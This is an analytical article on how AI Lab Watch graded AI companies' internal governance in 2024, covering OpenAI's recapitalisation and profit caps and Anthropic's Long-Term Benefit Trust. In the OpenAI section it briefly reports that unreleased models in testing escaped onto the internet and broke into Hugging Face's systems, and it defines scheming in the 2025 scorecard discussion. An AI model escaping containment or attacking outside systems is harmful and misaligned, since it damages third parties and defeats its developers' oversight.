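# AI Lab Watch's 2024 grading of AI companies' internal governance

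## How AI Lab Watch scored internal governance

AI Lab Watch was a public scorecard of how well leading AI companies guarded against extreme risks from their own technology. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes on AI strategy and governance, launched it on 30 April 2024 and maintained it until September 2025. The first version covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, and its categories included risk assessment, deployment, security and internal governance. Internal governance means the legal form, board, incentives and staff procedures that determine who can make or stop a company's decisions.

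Before the launch, Stein-Perlman had spent about a year posting on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk, on topics including the companies' public statements on governance and OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. He had also written a rapid review, *AI Safety Policies*, with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and six others in the autumn of 2023. *AI Safety Policies* compared what six companies had published about their safety practices with 42 practices that the British government had just recommended. Stein-Perlman used much the same method for the scorecard. He wrote down what a responsible company would do, looked for public evidence that each company did it, and gave points accordingly.

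Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, described the site as unincorporated, unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me", although a friend, Michael Keenan, had done most of the web development. He had first meant the project to attract public attention, but realised some weeks before the launch that it would not. He told one commenter that a version built for publicity would need criteria that more people could agree on, the backing of a credible organisation, and recognised experts to do the scoring. He expected somebody else to produce one soon. In December 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published an index much like that, the *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Outside reviewers gave six companies letter grades in six categories, one of which was "governance and accountability".

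### Why a company's structure might matter

Safety tests can delay a release, which costs money, so commercial pressure gives a company a reason to cut them short. Rules about who sits on the board, or how much investors may earn, can weaken that pressure or give someone the power to resist it. *Harvard Law Review*'s survey *Artificial Intelligence* says the boards at OpenAI and Anthropic have unusually wide discretion because the founders doubted the profit motive and wanted directors to consider people other than shareholders, such as consumers and employees. Fan and Nguyen, in a law article on AI start-ups, likewise trace the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to concerns about safety.

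According to Lawfare, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School agrees about the purpose of these structures but doubts that they will restrain the profit motive. He argues that an internal safety team or committee will not survive a clash with the chief executive unless the company's fundamental structure contains some counterweight. If he is right, a grader should give substantial credit for powers that a chief executive cannot remove, and much less for bodies that the chief executive can dissolve.

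One such structural device is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Shareholders might sue the directors of an ordinary company for giving up profit for the sake of safety, and the PBC form gives directors a defence. It does not oblige them to put safety first, and its effect depends a good deal on how the purpose is worded. Anthropic, a PBC registered in Delaware, commits itself to the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure Mandate* (2025). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023. Its purpose was broad enough to suit almost any business. The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) records it as having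 "a material positive impact on society and the environment".

A profit cap limits what investors can earn and sends any excess to a nonprofit. Under a cap of ten times the original stake, somebody who invests $1 million can take out at most $10 million, however valuable the company becomes. Investors still have an incentive to seek ordinary profits, but the cap removes their reason to push for the enormous profits a company might make by building very powerful AI before anyone else.

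A non-disparagement agreement is a contract that forbids current or former staff from criticising the company. Such agreements can affect safety because employees are often the only people who know whether a company follows its own rules. When they cannot speak, regulators, journalists and people compiling scorecards have to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

### Criteria, weights and the missing scores

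Each category on the scorecard consisted of several weighted criteria. A company's category score was the weighted average of its results on those criteria, and its overall percentage was the weighted average of its category scores. If a criterion counts for 20% of its category, a company that fails it completely and meets all the others scores 80% in that category. If the category counts for 10% of the total, the failure lowers the company's overall score by two percentage points.

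The most detailed account of the weights within internal governance comes from a critic, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. By his reading, in a comment on the launch, about 20% of the points were for not using non-disparagement agreements and 30% were for whistleblower policies, meaning procedures and protections for staff who report dangerous or improper conduct. He also thought that the category depended heavily on whether a company was a public benefit corporation or a nonprofit. On these figures, half of the points were for staff protections and the other half were for everything else, including legal form. These are one reader's figures, and Hendrycks put a double question mark after the 20%.

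The five companies' 2024 scores for internal governance do not appear in Stein-Perlman's launch post, the discussion under it or his later announcements, and in 2025 a new scorecard replaced the one that contained them. The full list of criteria and the category's share of the total are missing too. Hendrycks called the scores odd because he thought older and larger companies had more internal constraints than start-ups did, which implies that OpenAI and Anthropic had scored higher than at least some of their bigger rivals. He quoted no numbers for this category. A commenter called Linch observed that the site rated OpenAI and Anthropic as the "least-bad options" overall.

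Hendrycks had several complaints about the weights. He recalled that California, where most of these companies are headquartered, already gave whistleblowers many protections, so a company's own policy might add little. He thought that in practice PBC status only made a company harder to sue. He also asked why a company earned no points for having a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee, which are standard ways for banks and other large firms to monitor themselves.

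The complaint about whistleblowers is weaker than it looks. Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report lawbreaking, and in 2024 few laws governed the training or release of powerful AI models. An employee who thought a planned release was dangerous but legal would have had to rely on the company's policy. The point about PBCs is stronger, since protection from lawsuits only helps directors who already want to pursue the public purpose.

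A chief executive can usually dismiss a chief risk officer, so whether having one deserves points depends on how far one accepts Tallarita's argument. A later rating, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), includes one criterion for an executive risk officer with sufficient resources and another for a risk committee of managers that meets regularly. Anthropic received 75% for the risk officer, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI received zero. Meta received 25% for the committee, and the other four received zero. So the two criteria, at least as applied in 2025, did not lift the large established companies above the start-ups. They also counted for little. The risk officer criterion made up 17% of a group of criteria that made up 20% of a category that made up 25% of the rating, or 0.85% of the whole.

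Stein-Perlman thanked Hendrycks, called this kind of feedback very helpful, and said he had some factual disagreements that he might set out later. He did not say whether any of them concerned the governance weights.

### What outsiders can judge

Stein-Perlman acknowledged from the start that he could only score what companies made public. The clearest example came from another category, where Hendrycks remarked that Google protected its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Stein-Perlman replied that he had the same impression but could find no objective criterion, based on public information, that would capture it, and he asked for suggestions. Hendrycks mentioned Google's use of physical security keys for logging in, but was unsure what a good checklist would look like.

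The same problem is worse for governance, because much of it happens in board meetings and private contracts. Another commenter proposed a separate row for transparency, covering whether a company encouraged whistleblowing, reported bad news about safety as well as good, and published enough for outsiders to judge its safety culture and governance. Stein-Perlman asked what a company could publish to show that its safety culture and governance were adequate, and said that criteria should ideally be "objectively evaluable", with as few opaque judgement calls as possible. The commenter's suggestions included anonymous staff surveys about safety, regular public reports on whether the company was keeping its commitments, a promise to disclose negative safety findings, and rewards for whistleblowers. The commenter also suggested publishing the main governance documents, and said this had at first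 seemed too basic to mention.

Most of those items are easy to check, but it is much easier to confirm that a company has published a whistleblower policy than to find out whether anyone dares to use it. Commenters raised a similar worry about the scorecard in general, that a company might collect points just by saying it would do something. Hendrycks thought the scorecard gave too much credit for voluntary promises, which companies can easily break. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments*, Stein-Perlman wrote that a company which identifies a good action should announce it and, where relevant, demonstrate that it is carrying it out, partly because the announcement makes the company more likely to follow through. That argument supports giving some credit for a published policy, but it helps less in deciding how much a policy is worth when nobody outside the company can see whether it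 works.

### The questions to the companies

About a week before the launch, Stein-Perlman tried to fill some of the gaps by asking the companies questions. *Questions for labs* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), published on 1 May, lists most of them. Some were about a single company's arrangements, such as OpenAI's plans for its profit cap, the details of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that elects some of the company's directors) and how much control Google had over DeepMind. Stein-Perlman also asked several companies whether staff with safety concerns had a process to follow, whether internal oversight bodies had a mandate to prevent extreme risks, and whether the company could promise that it did not use non-disparagement agreements or otherwise discourage current and former staff and board members from speaking candidly.

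Stein-Perlman could not reach Microsoft, and by the time of the post only one person had replied to his questions, in a personal capacity and without answering any of them. The lack of replies is poor evidence of bad governance. One reader pointed out that a company would be unwise to put some answers in writing, such as what Anthropic owed its investors, without long consultation with its lawyers. The same reader asked how long the companies had been given to reply. Stein-Perlman said they had been given one week, but that he would not have expected a reply even if he had waited longer. He said he had not tried hard to get answers and was not trying to shame anyone, though he rather hoped the answers to such basic questions were already written down somewhere. He was more critical of companies that had left their commitments ambiguous or had taken credit for an arrangement without publishing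 enough for others to tell whether they deserved it.

Stein-Perlman raised "Anthropic's score from 45 to 48" after Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, sent corrections and clarified a couple of the company's policies. Stein-Perlman named no category, so he most likely meant the overall percentage. He had not yet dealt with all of the feedback, and most of his questions to Anthropic remained open. No other company had sent substantive corrections. The three points came from better information about Anthropic, some of it previously private, and he reported no change in what the company did. A company with equally good policies that sent no corrections would not have gained those points.

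### The redesign and the end of the site

On 26 May 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) announced in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he had redone the content from scratch and replaced the old scorecard. In mid-July, the new table covered xAI and DeepSeek as well as the original five companies (AI Lab Watch, 2025). Internal governance was not among its seven categories, and none of the category descriptions mentioned boards, legal form, limits on profit or protections for staff.

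Anthropic's row shows how the weights worked. Multiplying each category score by the category's weight gives the points that it contributed to the total:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.88 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 0.63 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.52 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 1.44 |
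| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.36 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 2.80 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.84 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **27.47** |

The site displayed Anthropic's total as 27%, the highest of the seven companies; Google DeepMind had 21% and OpenAI 17%. Risk assessment and safety research supplied more than three quarters of Anthropic's points. It earned almost nothing for "scheming", despite the category's large weight. The term refers to an AI system that pretends to share its developers' aims while working to gain power. Anthropic's drop from 48 in 2024 to 27 in 2025 doesn't show whether it had become less safe, because the two scores used different criteria and weights.

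Stein-Perlman gave no reason for leaving out internal governance, either in the May announcement or in the newsletter version, AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*. According to the new home page, the weights reflected how important a criterion was for safety and how much signal it provided, and some important variables were hard to measure. That difficulty may explain the omission, although security would also be hard to measure and was kept.

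The scores and weights were described on the site as "largely judgment calls", though a year earlier Stein-Perlman had hoped for objective criteria. When Hatfield-Dodds asked why the site displayed so many numbers if its owner did not feel great about them, Stein-Perlman answered that they conveyed real information and were much better than any existing substitute. Another commenter asked what a score of 37% meant, but nobody in the thread explained.

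In September 2025 Stein-Perlman posted a notice on the home page saying that he was no longer maintaining the site and might return to it or hand it to someone else. He gave no reason. The most recent newsletter issue in Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* entry is from the same month. It covers the companies' lobbying over AI regulation, which Hendrycks had asked him to score when the site launched.

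## OpenAI's nonprofit control and profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money from investors. The same basic arrangement was in place when Stein-Perlman graded OpenAI in 2024. According to OpenAI (2019), the company's primary legal duty was to advance the OpenAI Charter, a set of principles for ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) benefits everyone. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

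By August 2024, the for-profit was a limited liability company that the nonprofit controlled through intermediate entities (Weiss, 2026, *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*). Microsoft had reportedly committed more than $13 billion but never had more than a non-voting observer on the board, and it gave up that role in July 2024.

The profit cap applied to staff as well as investors. For the first round of investors, it was 100 times the investment, so somebody who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Any of that investor's share of the profits above $1 billion would go to the nonprofit.

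Stein-Perlman explained in *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* that OpenAI had negotiated the cap with each later investor, which he and his friends had misunderstood. Altman, the chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was down to a single-digit multiple, but the press reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this increase. Stein-Perlman preferred to call OpenAI a company that tends to negotiate profit caps, rather than a "capped-profit company".

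An annual rise of 20% would have weakened the profit cap a good deal. Weiss mentions a rumour that Microsoft's first $1 billion investment, made in 2019, was capped at 20 times the amount invested. Rising at 20% a year, that cap would double in about four years and pass 100 times the investment in nine. An investment growing by less than 20% a year would fall further below its cap every year.

### The board crisis of November 2023

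On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, and the board reinstated Altman within a week. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove him, left the board. Sutskever, the chief scientist, had changed his mind after the vote. Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted for the dismissal, is still on the board.

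The board had the formal power that graders would look for. In most start-ups the founders and investors hold the board seats, but at OpenAI no investor had a vote on whether Altman stayed.

Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School, whose paper with Idan Reiter is the subject of Gioino's article, puts more weight on the outcome. The directors thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI, but they ended up with him in charge, safety-minded directors gone and leading safety researchers leaving too. Weiss's explanation is that directors who control the votes still depend on the people who control the money, computing power and expertise, and may give in if the company would otherwise fail. Tallarita's requirement of a counterweight that the chief executive cannot remove was therefore not enough, since the board lost even though Altman had no power to dismiss it.

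It is harder to say how far the structure was to blame. The directors gave staff very little explanation, and a board that had prepared its case and chosen a successor might have prevailed. One crisis isn't enough to tell whether the structure was weak or the decision was badly handled, but it is a reason for graders to consider how staff and business partners would respond before giving full marks for the power to dismiss a chief executive.

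### Stein-Perlman's questions and the exit agreements

In March 2024, after an outside law firm reviewed the crisis, OpenAI announced new corporate governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, and a board committee on mission and strategy. The following month, Stein-Perlman asked for details, particularly about the guidelines and the whistleblower policy, and asked what OpenAI planned to do about the profit cap.

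OpenAI has since settled two of these questions by publishing a whistleblower policy in October 2024 and ending the caps a year later. The guidelines are still largely unclear. They presumably matter, because a 2025 agreement with California requires the company to get the nonprofit's written approval to amend them. However, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, found in September 2026 that OpenAI had still not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

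Kelsey Piper answered his question about non-disparagement agreements in Vox on 17 May 2024, less than three weeks after the scorecard's launch. She reported that OpenAI required departing staff to sign one that lasted for life. Those who refused could lose vested equity, which they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left without signing, had expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth.

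Altman wrote the next day that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the obligation was mutual. The October 2024 policy explains how staff can raise concerns internally, including through the hotline, and confirms their right to go to government agencies.

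The contract suppressed evidence of its own existence, which is close to the worst case for a grade built from public information. A careful search in April 2024 could have found no sign of such agreements at OpenAI, but that would have been a poor reason to award the points, which made up about a fifth of the category by Hendrycks's reading. An explicit promise of the kind Stein-Perlman requested would be better evidence, because dozens of former employees would have known at once if it was false.

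### From capped returns to ordinary shares

In December 2024 OpenAI explained why it wanted a different structure. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, and it now expected to need much more. Investors also wanted OpenAI to remove its profit caps. Weiss cites a Reuters report that a $6.6 billion funding round depended on OpenAI doing so within two years.

Under the plan, the for-profit would become a PBC, and the nonprofit would give up control in return for shares and pursue separate charitable projects. In April 2025 the first Not For Private Gain letter, whose signatories included three Nobel laureates, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. The following month, according to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit's chairman announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The revised plan still removed the profit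 caps, and Not For Private Gain objected to their removal in a second letter.

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the new company at closing, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. All shareholders now own the same type of stock and benefit in proportion from any rise in its value, so investors' returns are no longer capped.

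Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the company's argument for the change in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). He wrote that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives, and that its stake would grow with the company's success. The Foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. By the end of 2025 its shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion, according to a tax filing obtained by *The New York Times* and summarised in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

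Exchanging the caps for ordinary shares favours the nonprofit if OpenAI does fairly well, but the caps would have given it more in the extreme case they were designed for. Suppose the old caps added up to $1 trillion and the nonprofit received only what exceeded them. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the caps, while a 26% stake would bring it $312 billion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, against $2.6 trillion from the stake. The two arrangements would give the nonprofit the same amount at a total payout of about $1.35 trillion. OpenAI has not published the real total of the caps, and this calculation leaves out the warrant and any dilution of the Foundation's stake by new shares.

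Weiss says profit caps on investors are frequently ineffective or easy to circumvent. A cap can only influence investors who mainly want a financial return, and large technology companies often invest for strategic reasons, such as early access to new products. Fortune (2024) made a similar point about companies that were reportedly considering investing in OpenAI at the time. Investors can also make money from a start-up through commercial deals. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. A cap on equity would not have limited that revenue, although revenue is not profit and the caps had gone by then. For comparison, Microsoft had invested a total of $13.8 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

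Weiss also expects caps to make investors more cautious about financial risk. Because they would have less to gain from future growth, they may be less willing to give up money now for safety work that pays off later.

The argument about commercial deals fits Microsoft much better than it fits a venture capital fund, which makes its money from shares. The investors of 2024 evidently thought the caps might cost them something, because they made their funding depend on the caps being removed. They had little reason to do that if caps were so easy to get around. A negotiated cap due to rise by 20% a year was a weak restraint, but OpenAI is worse off on this criterion without it.

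### The new company against the 2024 criteria

Several of the criteria for internal governance appear in Stein-Perlman's questions and Hendrycks's comments. OpenAI would probably score about as well as before on legal form, because the category gave credit to both nonprofits and public benefit corporations, and a nonprofit still controls OpenAI.

The duty to the mission is narrower than it was in 2019, when it covered the whole business. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. On other matters they can weigh the mission against those interests. A decision to raise a huge sum and build faster could affect safety by speeding up competition, yet directors might reasonably treat it as a financial question. Not For Private Gain points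 out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

Critics have also noticed that OpenAI dropped all references to safety from the mission statement in its tax filings. Fried thinks this matters little because the attorneys general still require a focus on safety, and the memorandum separately preserves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.

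The nonprofit has largely kept formal control of the board. The "74% control" that Fortune wrote it had ceded refers to ownership. The Foundation's Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, although the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole". The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or sell its main assets. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of mission or control.

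The weakness is that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board. The memorandum required that, within a year, one director besides the safety committee's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a matching condition. About six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who had worked at the company until 2021. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the safety committee and attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements but not their intent.

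The test of a director's independence has changed too. In 2024 a director counted as independent if they held no OpenAI equity, which was easy to define. A majority of the PBC's directors must now have no relationship that could compromise their judgement, but the PBC's own board decides who qualifies. Two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. They could also have passed the old test, which covered only equity.

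OpenAI has improved most on oversight of safety, which Stein-Perlman also asked about. It created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, after the scorecard's launch, and the committee now belongs to the Foundation. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted this power among the main reasons the final deal was much better than the original proposal. In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested two delays, that it had caused others by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back.

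A power to halt releases does not prevent harm from models that are still being tested. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee's remit includes how OpenAI develops models, but there is no public account of whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had dedicated staff. California has since sued the Foundation and the PBC over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

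The memorandum contains nothing about whistleblowers or non-disparagement agreements, so if Hendrycks read the weights correctly, the recapitalisation did not affect half of the category's points. OpenAI had improved on that half earlier, thanks in large part to a journalist and the former employees who talked to her.

A stock market listing would be the next test of the structure. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), but in September Altman ruled out a listing that year because of concerns about safety and alignment (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). The Class N shares would let the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sold its entire 26% stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit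 status*, wants the US securities regulator to examine this. If OpenAI's structure made a listing difficult, Fried would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. OpenAI cannot terminate the California memorandum without the state's written consent.

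## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and registered it as a PBC. They too wanted people without a financial stake to have power over the board, and they later gave a small group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), rather than a nonprofit, the right to elect some of its directors. Stein-Perlman spent much of 2024 trying to find out whether the Trust had any real power.

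### How the Trust works

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation (PBC) before it created the Trust. In its 2021 certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware, it promised to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found that later versions, in copies Stein-Perlman had obtained and shared, refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

Anthropic argued in September 2023 that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, who therefore still have a strong incentive to put stockholders first.

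Anthropic created a class of stock, Class T, and issued it only to the Trust. The stock has almost no financial value, but it lets the Trust elect and remove a set number of directors. That number rose in stages, depending on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised. On a board of five, the Trust could elect one director from autumn 2023, two from July 2024 and three, a majority, from November 2024.

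Anthropic's argument for the Trust rests on externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal that fall on people outside it. The public cannot bargain with a company over factory pollution or an AI catastrophe the way customers, staff and suppliers can bargain over prices and terms. Anthropic expected AI to have externalities of unprecedented size and thought the law had not caught up with them. It intended the Trust for extreme cases, such as making sure that the company's leaders check future models for catastrophic risks and do not simply race to release them first. It did not expect the Trust to interfere in ordinary commercial decisions. Anthropic phased in the Trust's powers because the structure was an experiment that might need correcting, and because it thought young companies work better with fewer people to consult.

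Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing a new trustee. They can ask the company for any information they reasonably need, although it may withhold some, for example to protect customers' confidentiality. Trustees and stockholders can agree to change the Trust's powers. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change them without the trustees'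 consent, a provision Anthropic called a "failsafe". The required supermajority would grow over time.

### Could stockholders overrule it?

In May 2024, Stein-Perlman argued on AI Lab Watch that the Trust might be powerless. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or said how large the supermajority had to be. If Amazon and Google held a large share of the votes, a few investors interested mainly in profit might easily reach that supermajority. The lawyers had also mentioned a clause that let the company and certain long-standing stockholders "enforce" the Trust, and he could not tell what that meant. The Trust was due to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic had not said whether it had done so, or who its current directors and trustees were.

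Stockholders might not need to use their power, because trustees may avoid a conflict they expect to lose. Stein-Perlman objected to keeping the percentages secret, and could think of no good reason for it unless they were embarrassing. He did not insist that the Trust should be as powerful as possible, and accepted that somebody might need to step in if it collapsed or acted illegitimately.

One reader thought "powerless" was too strong, since nobody calls the US president powerless just because Congress can override a veto. The comparison works only if overriding the Trust is about as difficult, which outsiders could not check. Another commenter thought few boards are very effective, and outsiders should assume a new structure isn't either until they see a good deal of evidence that it is.

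Stein-Perlman obtained the certificate of incorporation from Delaware the following month. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives the missing thresholds. Stockholders could approve a change to the Trust's powers either in a single vote or in three separate votes that all had to pass. Both routes became harder in November 2025, a year after the last stage of the phase-in.

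| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single vote of all voting stock | 75% | 85% |
| Separate votes: founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Separate votes: stock from the first main funding round (Series A) | Majority | 50% |
| Separate votes: other investors' voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |

The Trust's own stock and non-voting stock did not count. The separate votes always needed the founders' support, so investors could act against the founders' wishes only by winning the single vote. Stein-Perlman could not tell how hard that would be without knowing who held the voting stock.

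The change also needed the approval of at least 75% of the board. On a full board of five, that meant four directors, so any two could block the change. The Trust could therefore protect its powers under the certificate with two loyal directors, which is less than a majority. On a board of seven, the same rule would require six votes, and two directors could still block the change.

This protection was stronger than Anthropic's talk of a failsafe had suggested, but it covered only the certificate. Stein-Perlman expected most of the stockholders' real power over the Trust to come from the trust agreement, which he still could not read. He also thought another safeguard in the certificate was too narrow. It required Anthropic to give the Trust five days' notice before selling or transferring stock with half or more of the votes. He would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he said he did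 not know how much trouble that would cause.

He later changed his mind on two points in Anthropic's favour. Somebody independent of the company told him that the enforcement clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules. That is plausible, because the Trust exists to pursue a purpose and has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees. He had not verified the advice and remained somewhat suspicious. He also tried to work out who owned which shares, and tentatively concluded that the thresholds were "super reasonable", although Amazon's and Google's investments still confused him. He continued to ask Anthropic to announce major changes to the Trust promptly, and either to publish the agreement or to let somebody he trusted read it.

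### Empty seats

By then Stein-Perlman was more worried about how little the Trust was using its powers. Matheny had left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and the remaining trustees had not replaced them. The Trust did not elect its first director, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, until May 2024.

Later that year an Anthropic employee wrote that the board offered an independent perspective on important safety decisions. Stein-Perlman relayed the objection that the board consisted of two executives, one investor and "one other guy". A commenter replied that from November the Trust would have chosen three of the five directors, and that it would be reasonable to call such a board independent.

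The reply described what the Trust was entitled to do, but the Trust had been able to elect its second director since July and had not yet done so. It also did not seem on course to elect a third in November. It could also have used one of its seats to keep an insider such as Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, took a Trust seat on Anthropic's board in May 2025. The Trust reached a majority on 14 April 2026, 17 months later than originally scheduled, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reproduces the company's announcement. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the board had grown to seven seats by then and that the Trust had held the right to elect four of them since February.

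The Trust-elected majority on the board lasted less than six weeks. Kreps resigned on 22 May, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders, and his seat was still empty in late October. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least five months the Trust had the right to elect a majority, but its directors could not outvote the others. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by filling the seat.

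Shah, who chairs the Trust, is the only original trustee left. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, had joined, but by October he was no longer a trustee. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One place was vacant.

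Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of these four is known mainly for AI safety work. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be adequate for choosing directors, but it is a bigger drawback if the trustees must judge for themselves whether the board is handling a dangerous model properly.

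### Non-disparagement clauses

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. At the end of June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that he knew from private information that the company had asked at least one employee to sign one and keep it secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in early July that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had begun removing them from its standard agreements on 1 June, two weeks after Piper's report on OpenAI, because it had decided that they conflicted with its mission.

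McCandlish said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. He said Anthropic would not enforce the old terms against people who raised concerns about safety, but his wording did not clearly cover other kinds of criticism.

The practice was milder than OpenAI's because, according to McCandlish, Anthropic had never made staff risk losing equity they had already earned. But secret agreements created the same difficulty in grading both companies.

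### The flotation of November 2026

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, most of which are meant to separate voting rights from financial rights.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
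| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

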